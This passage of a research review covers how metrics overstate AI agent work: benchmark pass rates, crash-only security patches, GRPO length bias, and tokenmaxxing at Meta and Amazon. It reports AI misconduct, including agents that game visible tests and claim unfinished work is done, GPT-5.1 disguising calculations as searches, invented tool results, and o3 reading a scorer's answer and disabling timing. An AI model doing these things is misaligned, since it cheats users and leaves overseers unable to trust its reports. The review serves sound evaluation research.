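| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 3 | All of 6 | All of 10 |
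|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| 79% | 49% | 24% | 9% |
| 94% | 83% | 69% | 54% |

The 63% and the 8% can therefore both be accurate. The share of tests passed measures how much of the work an agent did, and it is misleading only when someone reads it as the share of assignments that are ready to use.

Assuming independence explains the size of the gap but not the result of a second experiment, in which Xuan and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra all the requirements at the start. The agent passed nearly 79% of the tests. At that rate, it would meet six independent requirements about 24% of the time, yet it again completed 8 of the 101 assignments. The assignments are large, with reference solutions averaging nearly 3,000 added lines, and most of them probably contain some part that the agent fails even when it knows what to build.

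Cornelißen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right colleague, but never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% concerned a requirement the agent already knew about. The agent reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests. An evaluator who counted the items ticked off in its handover notes would have overestimated its progress by almost half.

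When every test must pass, one bad test can fail a correct assignment. If each of six tests wrongly rejected good work 2% of the time, a perfect agent would complete only 89% of assignments. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the colleagues in SWE-CoWork, and real colleagues might give more or less help.

Stripe, a payments company, found a smaller gap when it tested agents on connecting software to its payment system. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every check. If each run had five independent checks, each with a 78.1% chance of passing, about 29% of runs would pass all five.

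Newer models can do well under an all-or-nothing rule. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 full workdays in a company and counts a day as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. With six independent responsibilities a day, solving 69.6% of the days would require about 94% reliability on each. The work differs from SWE-CoWork's programming assignments, so comparing completion rates across the two benchmarks does not measure progress between models.

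### Security patches that stop a crash but leave the bug

Security researchers often demonstrate a bug with a *proof of concept*, an input that makes the program crash. Many benchmarks for security patches run this input again and count the patch as a success if the program no longer crashes. An agent can pass by blocking that one input without fixing the underlying bug.

Researchers at Northwestern University used 112 real bugs from 84 projects to test how often AI-written patches stop a crash without correctly fixing the bug. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the tests that maintainers had written for the real fix in only about 61%. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash therefore failed the maintainers' tests. In an example from the programming language PHP, one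 patch corrects the faulty logic. Another prevents the crash by making PHP report an error whenever an input looks unusual, but this also rejects inputs that PHP is supposed to handle. Both patches pass PHP's existing tests, but only the first passes the test written for the real fix.

The Northwestern researchers describe a patch that hides the bug as "strictly worse than no fix at all", because the code's owner believes the problem is solved. Such patches pass the crash test without fixing the bug, which is what matters most. This doesn't make stopping the crash negatively correlated with success across all patches, since correct patches stop it too.

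Maintainers' tests can also give the wrong result for a patch. One agent wrote a correct fix, but the test it added clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark recorded a failure. Success on the C and C++ bugs rose by 20 points when the prompt explained how to build and test the code, so part of the original failure rate came from the set-up. Other errors raised scores. With web search available, one agent downloaded the real fix within its first four tool calls and then reported that its patch took the same approach.

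Scores based on a single crash are already close to the maximum. *PatchBench* (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an older set of 300 security tasks, and the agent passed 97.3%. The paper warns that the agent may have remembered published fixes, and that blocking one input is weak evidence of a sound repair.

*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, describes a dispute that involves the same distinction. The password-manager company 1Password found that AI systems fully fixed complex vulnerabilities without materially changing the program's behaviour only 26.0% of the time. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the same work and, after excluding cases where the agent seemed to have used the official fix, found that 86% of the patches blocked the supplied exploit. It also found that 1Password had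 told agents in some prompts to apply the wrong fix or not to test. Those faults probably made the 26.0% figure too low, but the 86% figure can't replace it, because blocking one exploit is a much easier standard than fully fixing the vulnerability.

### Agents that could run the tests while they worked

On SWE-bench the agent cannot see the tests, so it cannot deliberately write code that does no more than pass them. In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied what happens when an agent can run the tests as it works. They gave two agents, one based on Claude Opus 4.7 and one on GPT-5.5, a working data table written for the web framework React. The agents had to rebuild it for another framework, Angular, as a reusable library that other programmers could add to their own programs.

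The researchers checked the result with 222 tests of the table's behaviour. A library does nothing visible by itself, so the tests ran on a small demonstration program that was supposed to use it. The agents could not read the tests, but those with access could run them and see each test's name and whether it passed. One version of the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and another omitted this warning.

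The researchers then inspected four parts of each library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard. A part was *dead* if the library contained it but the demonstration program used its own copy, and *missing* if the library had no working version. Each agent made three runs in each condition.

| Access to the tests | Agent | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with dead or missing parts |
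|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with the warning | GPT | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without the warning | GPT | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The GPT run that passed only 161 tests had access to them but never ran them. The 11 runs that used the tests all scored 221 or 222. In seven of these, the agent had written at least one of the four features straight into the demonstration program. The worst run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent reported that it had finished the job.

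Ma and colleagues replaced the dead parts with code that does nothing and reran the tests to confirm that those parts were unused. When they disabled the resizing code in one GPT library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a Claude library that the demonstration program did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

Across the 18 runs, the number of tests passed correlates at −0.57 with how many of the four parts the library actually supplied, so runs that passed more tests tended to do worse by this criterion. Access to the tests produced this correlation by raising scores and encouraging agents to bypass the library.

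The criterion covers only part of what the user wanted, though. The libraries built without access to the tests were genuine but unfinished, missing 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. With access, four of Claude's six runs produced a library that scored perfectly and worked in all four parts. But none of the six included the file needed to publish the library or any test files of Claude's own, which the tests did not check for. Without access, Claude had always included the publishing file and 10 or 11 test files.

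Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. The runs with dead or missing parts do count as reward hacking under the wider definition, which also covers the database that stored no values. The study covers only two agents and one task, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

The problem also occurs outside libraries. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents build other agents to a user's requirements. They often fitted their work to the examples they could see, or delivered code that looked complete when little of it worked.

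### FrontierCode and grading for acceptance

The coding company Cognition designed a benchmark around whether maintainers would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. They also listed the *blockers*, the faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Other patches earn a weighted score that includes readability and style, so a model's average score is not the share of its patches that a maintainer would accept.

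FrontierCode still runs tests, but adds checks for the kinds of fault that led METR's maintainers to reject patches. One checks whether a patch changes files it doesn't need to change. Another runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Before FrontierCode's tests run, a language model can adapt them to the names the agent chose, so that a good patch isn't rejected over a function name.

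A C++ task shows how demanding the blockers can be. The agent must create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changed the function, the warning could be split between two places. The maintainer treated this as a reason to refuse the patch, and no test of the current output would have detected it.

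On the 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 came first with 13.4%. GPT-5.5 came second with 6.3%, but used as little as a quarter of the tokens. On all 150 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison. The difference between scores on the two versions is not a valid measure of progress.

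FrontierCode's accuracy still needs outside confirmation. Lu and colleagues say it accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same announcement they say 81% is the reduction in errors of both kinds, including rejections of correct solutions. Part of the grading also relies on a language model to assess code quality. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*, and labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for that benchmark.

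### Whether the ranking of models survives

The evidence suggests that when agents cannot see the tests, pass rates overstate how often their patches are acceptable but still help to rank models. METR's four Claude models ranked in the same order by patches accepted as by tests passed, although Opus 4's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly vanished. A model that passes far more hidden tests than another is therefore probably also better at writing acceptable patches. Five models are too few to estimate how often the order would change, and overly strict tests make some individual scores too low.

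Small differences in score are much less reliable. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of METR's 95 tasks and Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. In SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 passed slightly more tests than GPT-6 Astra, 63.8% against 62.9%, but completed one fewer assignment. A single task separates the models in each comparison, so neither proves that the order is reversed.

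Remembered answers can produce larger differences. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The best score rose by slightly less than that, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Fengshuo Liu and colleagues argue in a September 2026 paper, cited in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), that the SWE-bench leaderboard "can no longer order its top entries". The score may therefore be nearly useless for comparing the top models, though it still separates strong models from weak ones.

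The clearest negative correlation appears in Ma and colleagues' experiment, where agents could run the tests while they worked. Many companies use coding agents this way, and running tests does help an agent find its mistakes. But if the agent has already used the tests, a buyer cannot tell from a perfect result whether it built the library or only the demonstration. The buyer needs a check the agent has not seen, such as installing the library in a different program.

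## Training runs that reward activity

In the data-table experiment, some agents that could run the tests bypassed the library they were supposed to build. Training can turn such a shortcut into a habit, because it repeats tasks thousands of times and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The best-documented habit of this kind is writing longer responses.

### Longer answers from preference training

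Preference training uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores that a reward model gives a language model's answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the increase comes from longer answers. They trained versions of Llama-7B, an early open-weight model, on three sets of preferences, then compared the scores of similar-length answers from before and after training.

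| Preference data | Tokens per answer, before and after | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate over starting model, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long-form questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored almost the same before and after training, so nearly all of the gain in score came from writing longer answers.

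The last column comes from a second experiment, in which a formula replaced the reward model:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

This reward depends only on length, yet it produced win rates within two points of normal training. The judges were language models, which may have favoured long answers. But training for length must also have changed the writing in other ways. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, the picks averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%.

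### The length term in GRPO

Reasoning models learn largely from questions with checkable answers. Software can supply the reward for these, so a reward model's preference for length plays no part. Even so, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an influential reasoning model from 2025, wrote increasingly long answers during training. Many researchers took this as a sign of deeper reasoning, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth came from the training formula.

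The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), generates G answers to each question. Each answer gets a reward R, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's *advantage* A compares this reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, training adjusts the model to increase

J = (1/G) · Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) · Σₜ wᵢₜ·Aᵢ

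Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i, and wᵢₜ is the new probability of the answer's token t divided by its old probability. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The factor 1/Lᵢ makes this effect on each token weaker in longer answers.

Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1.

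| Answer | Tokens | Push per token in GRPO | Push per token with a fixed divisor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 200 | +0.005 | +0.001 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

Each token of the short wrong answer, including the one that ends it, gets five times the penalty of a token in the long wrong answer. When the model is wrong, training therefore discourages stopping early more than rambling. Among right answers, each token of a shorter answer gets more reward.

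Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model with each version. In both runs, answers lengthened as the reward rose, but with GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had nearly levelled off. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, without losing accuracy. The researchers also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose published formula doesn't contain it.

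Because Dr. GRPO removes two terms at once, the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from the length term. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation also made answers longer early in training. This extra growth occurred when the researchers trained only on penalties for wrong answers, but not when they trained only on rewards for right ones.

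The effect can also be small. In *R²PO* (2026), right answers to school mathematics problems stayed at about 212 tokens after 100 steps of GRPO, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. That comparison used only 100 questions.

### Length bias in newer training methods

A later method, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), made training more stable for some large models but still averaged over each answer's tokens. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same data with both methods. The model's answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

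The researchers attribute the difference to clipping, a rule that discards updates when an answer's probability has changed too much. GSPO discards more updates from wrong answers than from right ones. Updates from right answers then dominate, and the length term favours short answers. In ordinary GRPO, they think, updates from right and wrong answers roughly balance and the length term matters little, which is a milder view than Liu, Chen and colleagues take. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training questions made answers longer, even with GSPO.

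Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the averaging. It raised accuracy on a competition mathematics benchmark by up to 6.9% compared with GSPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues still call length a key metric and count its faster growth among LUSPO's benefits, although their experiments show that the training method can raise or lower length.

*ReSPO* (2026) describes another length bias in GSPO. The answers used in training usually come from a slightly older version of the model, and training has to correct for the difference. Suppose each token has become 1% more likely. A 100-token answer is then about 2.7 times as likely as before, and a 1,000-token answer about 21,000 times. GSPO gives both the same correction, 1.01, because it uses the average change per token. This keeps training stable but makes the strength of the correction depend on length.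 A drawback of Dr. GRPO is that it makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

### Penalties on length

Developers can also reduce the reward as an answer gets longer. This works best when they know how much output a task needs. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names the emotions in a video learned to list many emotion words, because extra guesses raised its chance of a match and synonyms were not penalized. The developers reduced the reward based on how many words the model listed relative to the reference answer.

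Reasoning has no such reference length. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that a short answer may reflect an easy request or a popular guess that ignored the input, while a long one may be repetitive or contain a necessary inference. Under a fixed penalty, its model eventually stopped reasoning before it had learned to do without reasoning. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a uniform penalty on every step severely reduced accuracy on hard mathematics problems. A penalty aimed at unnecessary steps and one spread evenly over the answer both reached 53.4% accuracy, but the first used 3,486 tokens and the second used 4,676.

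Another approach is to relax the penalty on hard questions, as *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) does for correct answers. One such method, ALP, uses the reward

reward = correctness − β · length · max(share of answers that are right, 1/G)

When the model answers each question eight times, the penalty per token is eight times as large on a question it always solves as on one it solves only once.

GRPO can also cancel the strength of a penalty, as *APR* (2026) explains. If every answer in a group is right and loses β per token, the rewards are 1 − βLᵢ. The advantage becomes

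Aᵢ = −β(Lᵢ − mean of L) / (β · standard deviation of L) = −(Lᵢ − mean of L) / (standard deviation of L)

β drops out, so halving the penalty changes nothing on these questions. *APR* avoids the problem by leaving out groups in which every answer is right, but shorter answers would probably do the least harm on those questions.

A well-chosen length penalty can improve accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of three small models, varying the type and strength of the penalty. In many comparisons, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. One model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer when trained with the ALP penalty, and 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens when trained without a penalty. For another model, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalty.

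The best reasoning length also depends on how people use the model. In Nohara and colleagues' experiments, when models were trained to write more, their most common answer was right on more problems, but their answers also varied more between attempts. A user who takes a majority vote over many attempts may therefore want longer reasoning than one who asks once.

### Tool-call hacking

An agent trained to do research can learn to search without using what it finds. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this *tool-call hacking*. The agent earns high rewards with correctly formatted calls and right answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The paper applies the term only to tools that retrieve information, since a wrong calculation or broken program is easier to notice.

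They describe two forms. In the first, the agent uses one tool or a fixed pattern of calls regardless of the question. In the second, the agent calls tools, but changing the results does not change its reasoning or its answer.

The usual training reward for such agents is

R = λ·R_format + (1 − λ)·R_answer

where λ sets the balance between valid formatting and a correct answer. Neither term counts tool calls, but neither checks whether the agent used the results. An agent that remembers the answer can make a pointless search and still earn full reward.

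Ma, Huang and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with this kind of reward and a larger set of tools. The retrained agent made 94.6% of its tool calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages found. It scored lower than the original on five of seven question sets. Relying on one tool doesn't prove that the agent ignored the results, since a search summary is sometimes enough. In a more direct test, the team replaced the text of a search result with the word "content". In the example they print, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then carried on. They say this was typical but don't report how often it happened.

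Their alternative, Proof-of-Use, rewards the use of evidence. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and cite the passages it relied on. Its reward is the average of three parts:

- A citation score, which is positive if the cited passages exist and the citations agree with the agent's "helpful" or "not helpful" verdict.
- A sensitivity score, for which the training software replaces cited text with irrelevant text and checks whether the agent becomes less likely to call it helpful. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent earns 0.7. When the agent has called a result unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise instead.
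- An answer score, which at first mainly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer and shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

The citation score alone would be easy to game, because an agent could cite any passage that exists. The sensitivity score makes this harder.

Across the seven question sets, the Proof-of-Use agent averaged 67.4%, compared with 60.2% for the retrained DeepResearcher. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered the Proof-of-Use agent's score on a biomedical benchmark by 1.7 points and the original DeepResearcher's by 7.1. The rewards may not be the only reason for the Proof-of-Use agent's higher scores, because it first learned from worked examples by GPT-5. But the examples were not enough by themselves, since an agent trained only on them averaged 41.9%.

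The scheme also gives no citation or evidence credit to an agent that answers without calling a tool. A correct answer from memory can earn less than a third of the maximum reward, so training still encourages the agent to search even when it could answer correctly without searching.

### Calculator hacking

A similar problem, *calculator hacking*, reached the public in GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the model used its browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. A count of searches would have included these calls. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, which covered four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI classifies it as reward hacking, but the paper gives no cause.

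The behaviour continued in later models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper behind the report, found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies and 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. They had predicted a GPT-5.4 rate of only 1.7 per 100,000 by having the model answer old conversations. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Replies that misstated a tool's output or invented a result also rose, from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000. These figures come from an automated grader, and GPT-5.4 is no longer a current model.

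### Reasoning training and the gaming of tests

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, estimated how much reasoning training increases reward hacking, which they call specification gaming. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In two of them, the model solves a programming problem with several tests, one of which expects a wrong output, so a program that passes every test must be wrong.

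The study compared four pairs of open-weight models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model gamed the task more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301%, or about fourfold, in the coding ones.

Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The researchers also can't tell whether training had rewarded similar cheating or whether the models' general style of reasoning led to it. Asking a model to reason more had a weaker effect. All six models cheated more overall at high effort than at low, but the margins of error overlapped for three, and every model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting.

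Visible scoring code may make cheating more likely. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Cheating was over 43 times more common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where o3 could read the entire scoring function. In one run, o3 had to write a fast program. Its code found the correct answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing.

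METR cautions that RE-Bench tasks are also harder and were run with different agent software, either of which could explain some of the gap. On RE-Bench, staff checked high-scoring runs for cheating and then inspected every run of the affected tasks, while on HCAST they reviewed only runs that another model had flagged. The true ratio could therefore be well below 43. METR regards the cheating as a habit learned in training, because the model gets no reward for its scores on METR's tests.

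The concern has continued with newer models. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more about how a task is graded or overseen as capability training progressed. Williams and colleagues found such reasoning in 62% to 76% of GPT-5.2's runs on tests for misbehaviour, but in only 0.12% of its real conversations. Cheating rates in tests may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use.

### Hidden checks, instructions and penalties for cheating

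Hiding the scoring code from the model removes one way to cheat, but it can also remove useful feedback. In the data-table experiment, agents that couldn't run the tests built genuine libraries but left them unfinished. Developers could let an agent run some tests while it works and base its reward partly on others it never sees. Proof-of-Use does something similar when it replaces evidence without telling the agent.

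Instructions help when they name the exact shortcut. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that such instructions reduced gaming in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rarely gamed to begin with. The instructions worked less well on the coding tasks, and developers can write them only for shortcuts they already know about. METR found that general instructions not to cheat made almost no difference to o3 on the task it tested. Giving models a permitted way to skip an impossible task sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but it had no effect on the other models or slightly increased their gaming.

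Developers can also penalise cheating that a monitoring model detects. METR warns that this rewards cheating the monitor misses, and may teach a model to hide its intentions. It suggests repairing the scoring code whenever the monitor finds a loophole, instead of penalising the model. But BenchJack, the tool that searches benchmarks for loopholes, often found a new one after its first had been closed.

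## Token spending and code volume in companies

Employees, like models in training, can raise a count without doing more useful work. In 2026, staff at several large technology companies used more tokens to look productive, a practice known as *tokenmaxxing*. Company figures for tokens, lines of code and hours of unattended work also come from people and AI systems working together, so they can rise because the AI has improved, because staff use it more, or because a manager is watching the number.

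### Token rankings at Meta and Amazon

A Meta employee built a ranking called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's Claude models. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the ranking tracked token use by more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each on average. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average.

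The cost of Meta's tokens is uncertain. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, estimated it at $900 million at list prices, which implies about $15 per million tokens. At the $5 per million that Munis uses for the top user, the total would be about $300 million. Most of an agent's tokens are text it has already read, and if nearly all of Meta's were repeated input billed at a tenth of the $5 price, the total would be closer to $30 million.

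Meta engineers told Orosz that many colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. They said the people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, as anyone could see by reading their prompts. But Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Neither claim rests on a published measurement, so nobody outside Meta can tell how many of the 60 trillion tokens were wasted.

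The ranking was shut down two days after the press reported it. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026) attributes this to concern about rewarding token consumption. The closing notice instead said that someone had shared the ranking's data outside the company. Meta said the employee had acted without being asked. Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers, so the closure is weak evidence that it had rejected the measure.

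Some Amazon staff climbed the company's ranking, Kirorank, by giving AI agents needless tasks. Amazon had told employees that token use would not count in their performance reviews, but *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several worried managers were watching it anyway. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

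Amazon officially said it closed the ranking because it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. But according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the ranking had also raised costs and asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". Both explanations may be true, since a ranking can increase both useful and useless activity.

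Some employees inflated their use only to avoid standing out. Salesforce showed engineers a minimum expected spend of $170 a month across two coding tools, along with their colleagues' spending, and many aimed for slightly above the average. A Microsoft engineer told Orosz that they asked an AI system questions the documentation already answered, even though this took ten times as long. The slower method used more tokens, so on those questions a higher token count went with lower productivity.

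### Counting tokens to encourage adoption

In LeadDev's survey of the software industry, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured the impact of AI by token use. 57% called this ineffective at gauging real value, and 19% called it effective. If everyone answered both questions, at least 15% thought the measure ineffective and worked for an organisation that used it. The survey records opinions, so it doesn't show how well token use tracks useful work.

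DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, makes a limited case for measuring how much developers use AI. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, notes that about 30% of developers have little or no trust in AI output. Ranking developers by use can get hesitant ones to try the tools, and a team cannot benefit from tools it doesn't use. A ranking can also identify heavy users who may have methods worth teaching to others.

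At that stage, the company wants to know whether people are using the tools, and a token count measures this fairly directly. The count becomes an activity proxy when managers treat it as a sign of productivity. Conaway thinks the drawbacks of rankings largely outweigh the benefits, and warns that rankings encourage waste, careless review and the hoarding of good techniques. DORA prefers measures such as the cost of each accepted change and the share of code that needs reworking.

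Shopify's experience suggests that a company can count tokens without these problems if someone also checks what the tokens are used for. Shopify started a token ranking in 2025, then renamed it a usage dashboard to discourage competition. Its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are building, and an automatic cut-off stops agents whose spending suddenly jumps. He told Orosz that a developer's cost per token was more informative than their total spending, because developers with expensive tokens were often doing in-depth work.

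Replacing token counts with another measure may not help. Salesforce introduced "agentic work units", which are meant to measure completed work, and reported 2.4 billion of them. Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* points out that Salesforce designed the formula, defines the unit and controls the benchmarks, so without an outside audit the new measure could be another vanity metric.

### More code, but few more releases

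Programmers save changes to their code in small batches called *commits*. To add a larger piece of work to a shared project, they submit a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before merging. A *release* is a packaged version of the software for people to use.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how each of these changed when developers adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives each measure as a multiple of its level before adoption. Interactive agents work alongside the developer. The last column also includes autocomplete and agents that work on their own.

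| Measure | Interactive agents alone | All AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, but the two figures don't cover the same tools. Autonomous agents cannot publish a release, so the study excludes them from the release figure. Without them, commits rose by about 140%. The release figure also covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. Commits rose much more than releases with or without the agents, but the exact difference is uncertain.

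The multiples are also averages of each developer's percentage change, and less active developers gained more. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. The 17.3 therefore doesn't mean the group as a whole wrote 17 times as much code.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline from lines to releases with a *weak-link* model. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing, and a shortage of either holds back the result. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by x and human effort stays the same, their fitted values imply that the next stage's output is multiplied by

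(0.75·x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete alone multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives 1.54 for files, then 1.30, 1.19, 1.13 and 1.09 for releases, close to the measured 1.10. No matter how much code the first stage produces, the next stage can grow by a factor of at most 1.59 unless people do more or the AI takes over some of their work. The close match doesn't test the model, because the researchers fitted it to these same autocomplete figures. Interactive agents raised files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts, probably because they also help with the later stages.

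The researchers then looked at whether people used the new software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome browser extensions roughly doubled from its 2023 level. Yet total use of each month's new products in their first three months was flat or falling. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

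### A company whose pull requests doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

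Developers do not appear to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with 10 lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. New features and bug fixes rose faster than routine maintenance. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target, and grew mainly after each developer began using AI. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain in output.

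The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. By these measures, the extra pull requests look like real work of roughly the usual quality.

However, the checks became less sensitive over the same period. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Developers don't reverse a faulty change if nobody notices the fault. He, Agarwal and colleagues say their measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, but the researchers can't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI.

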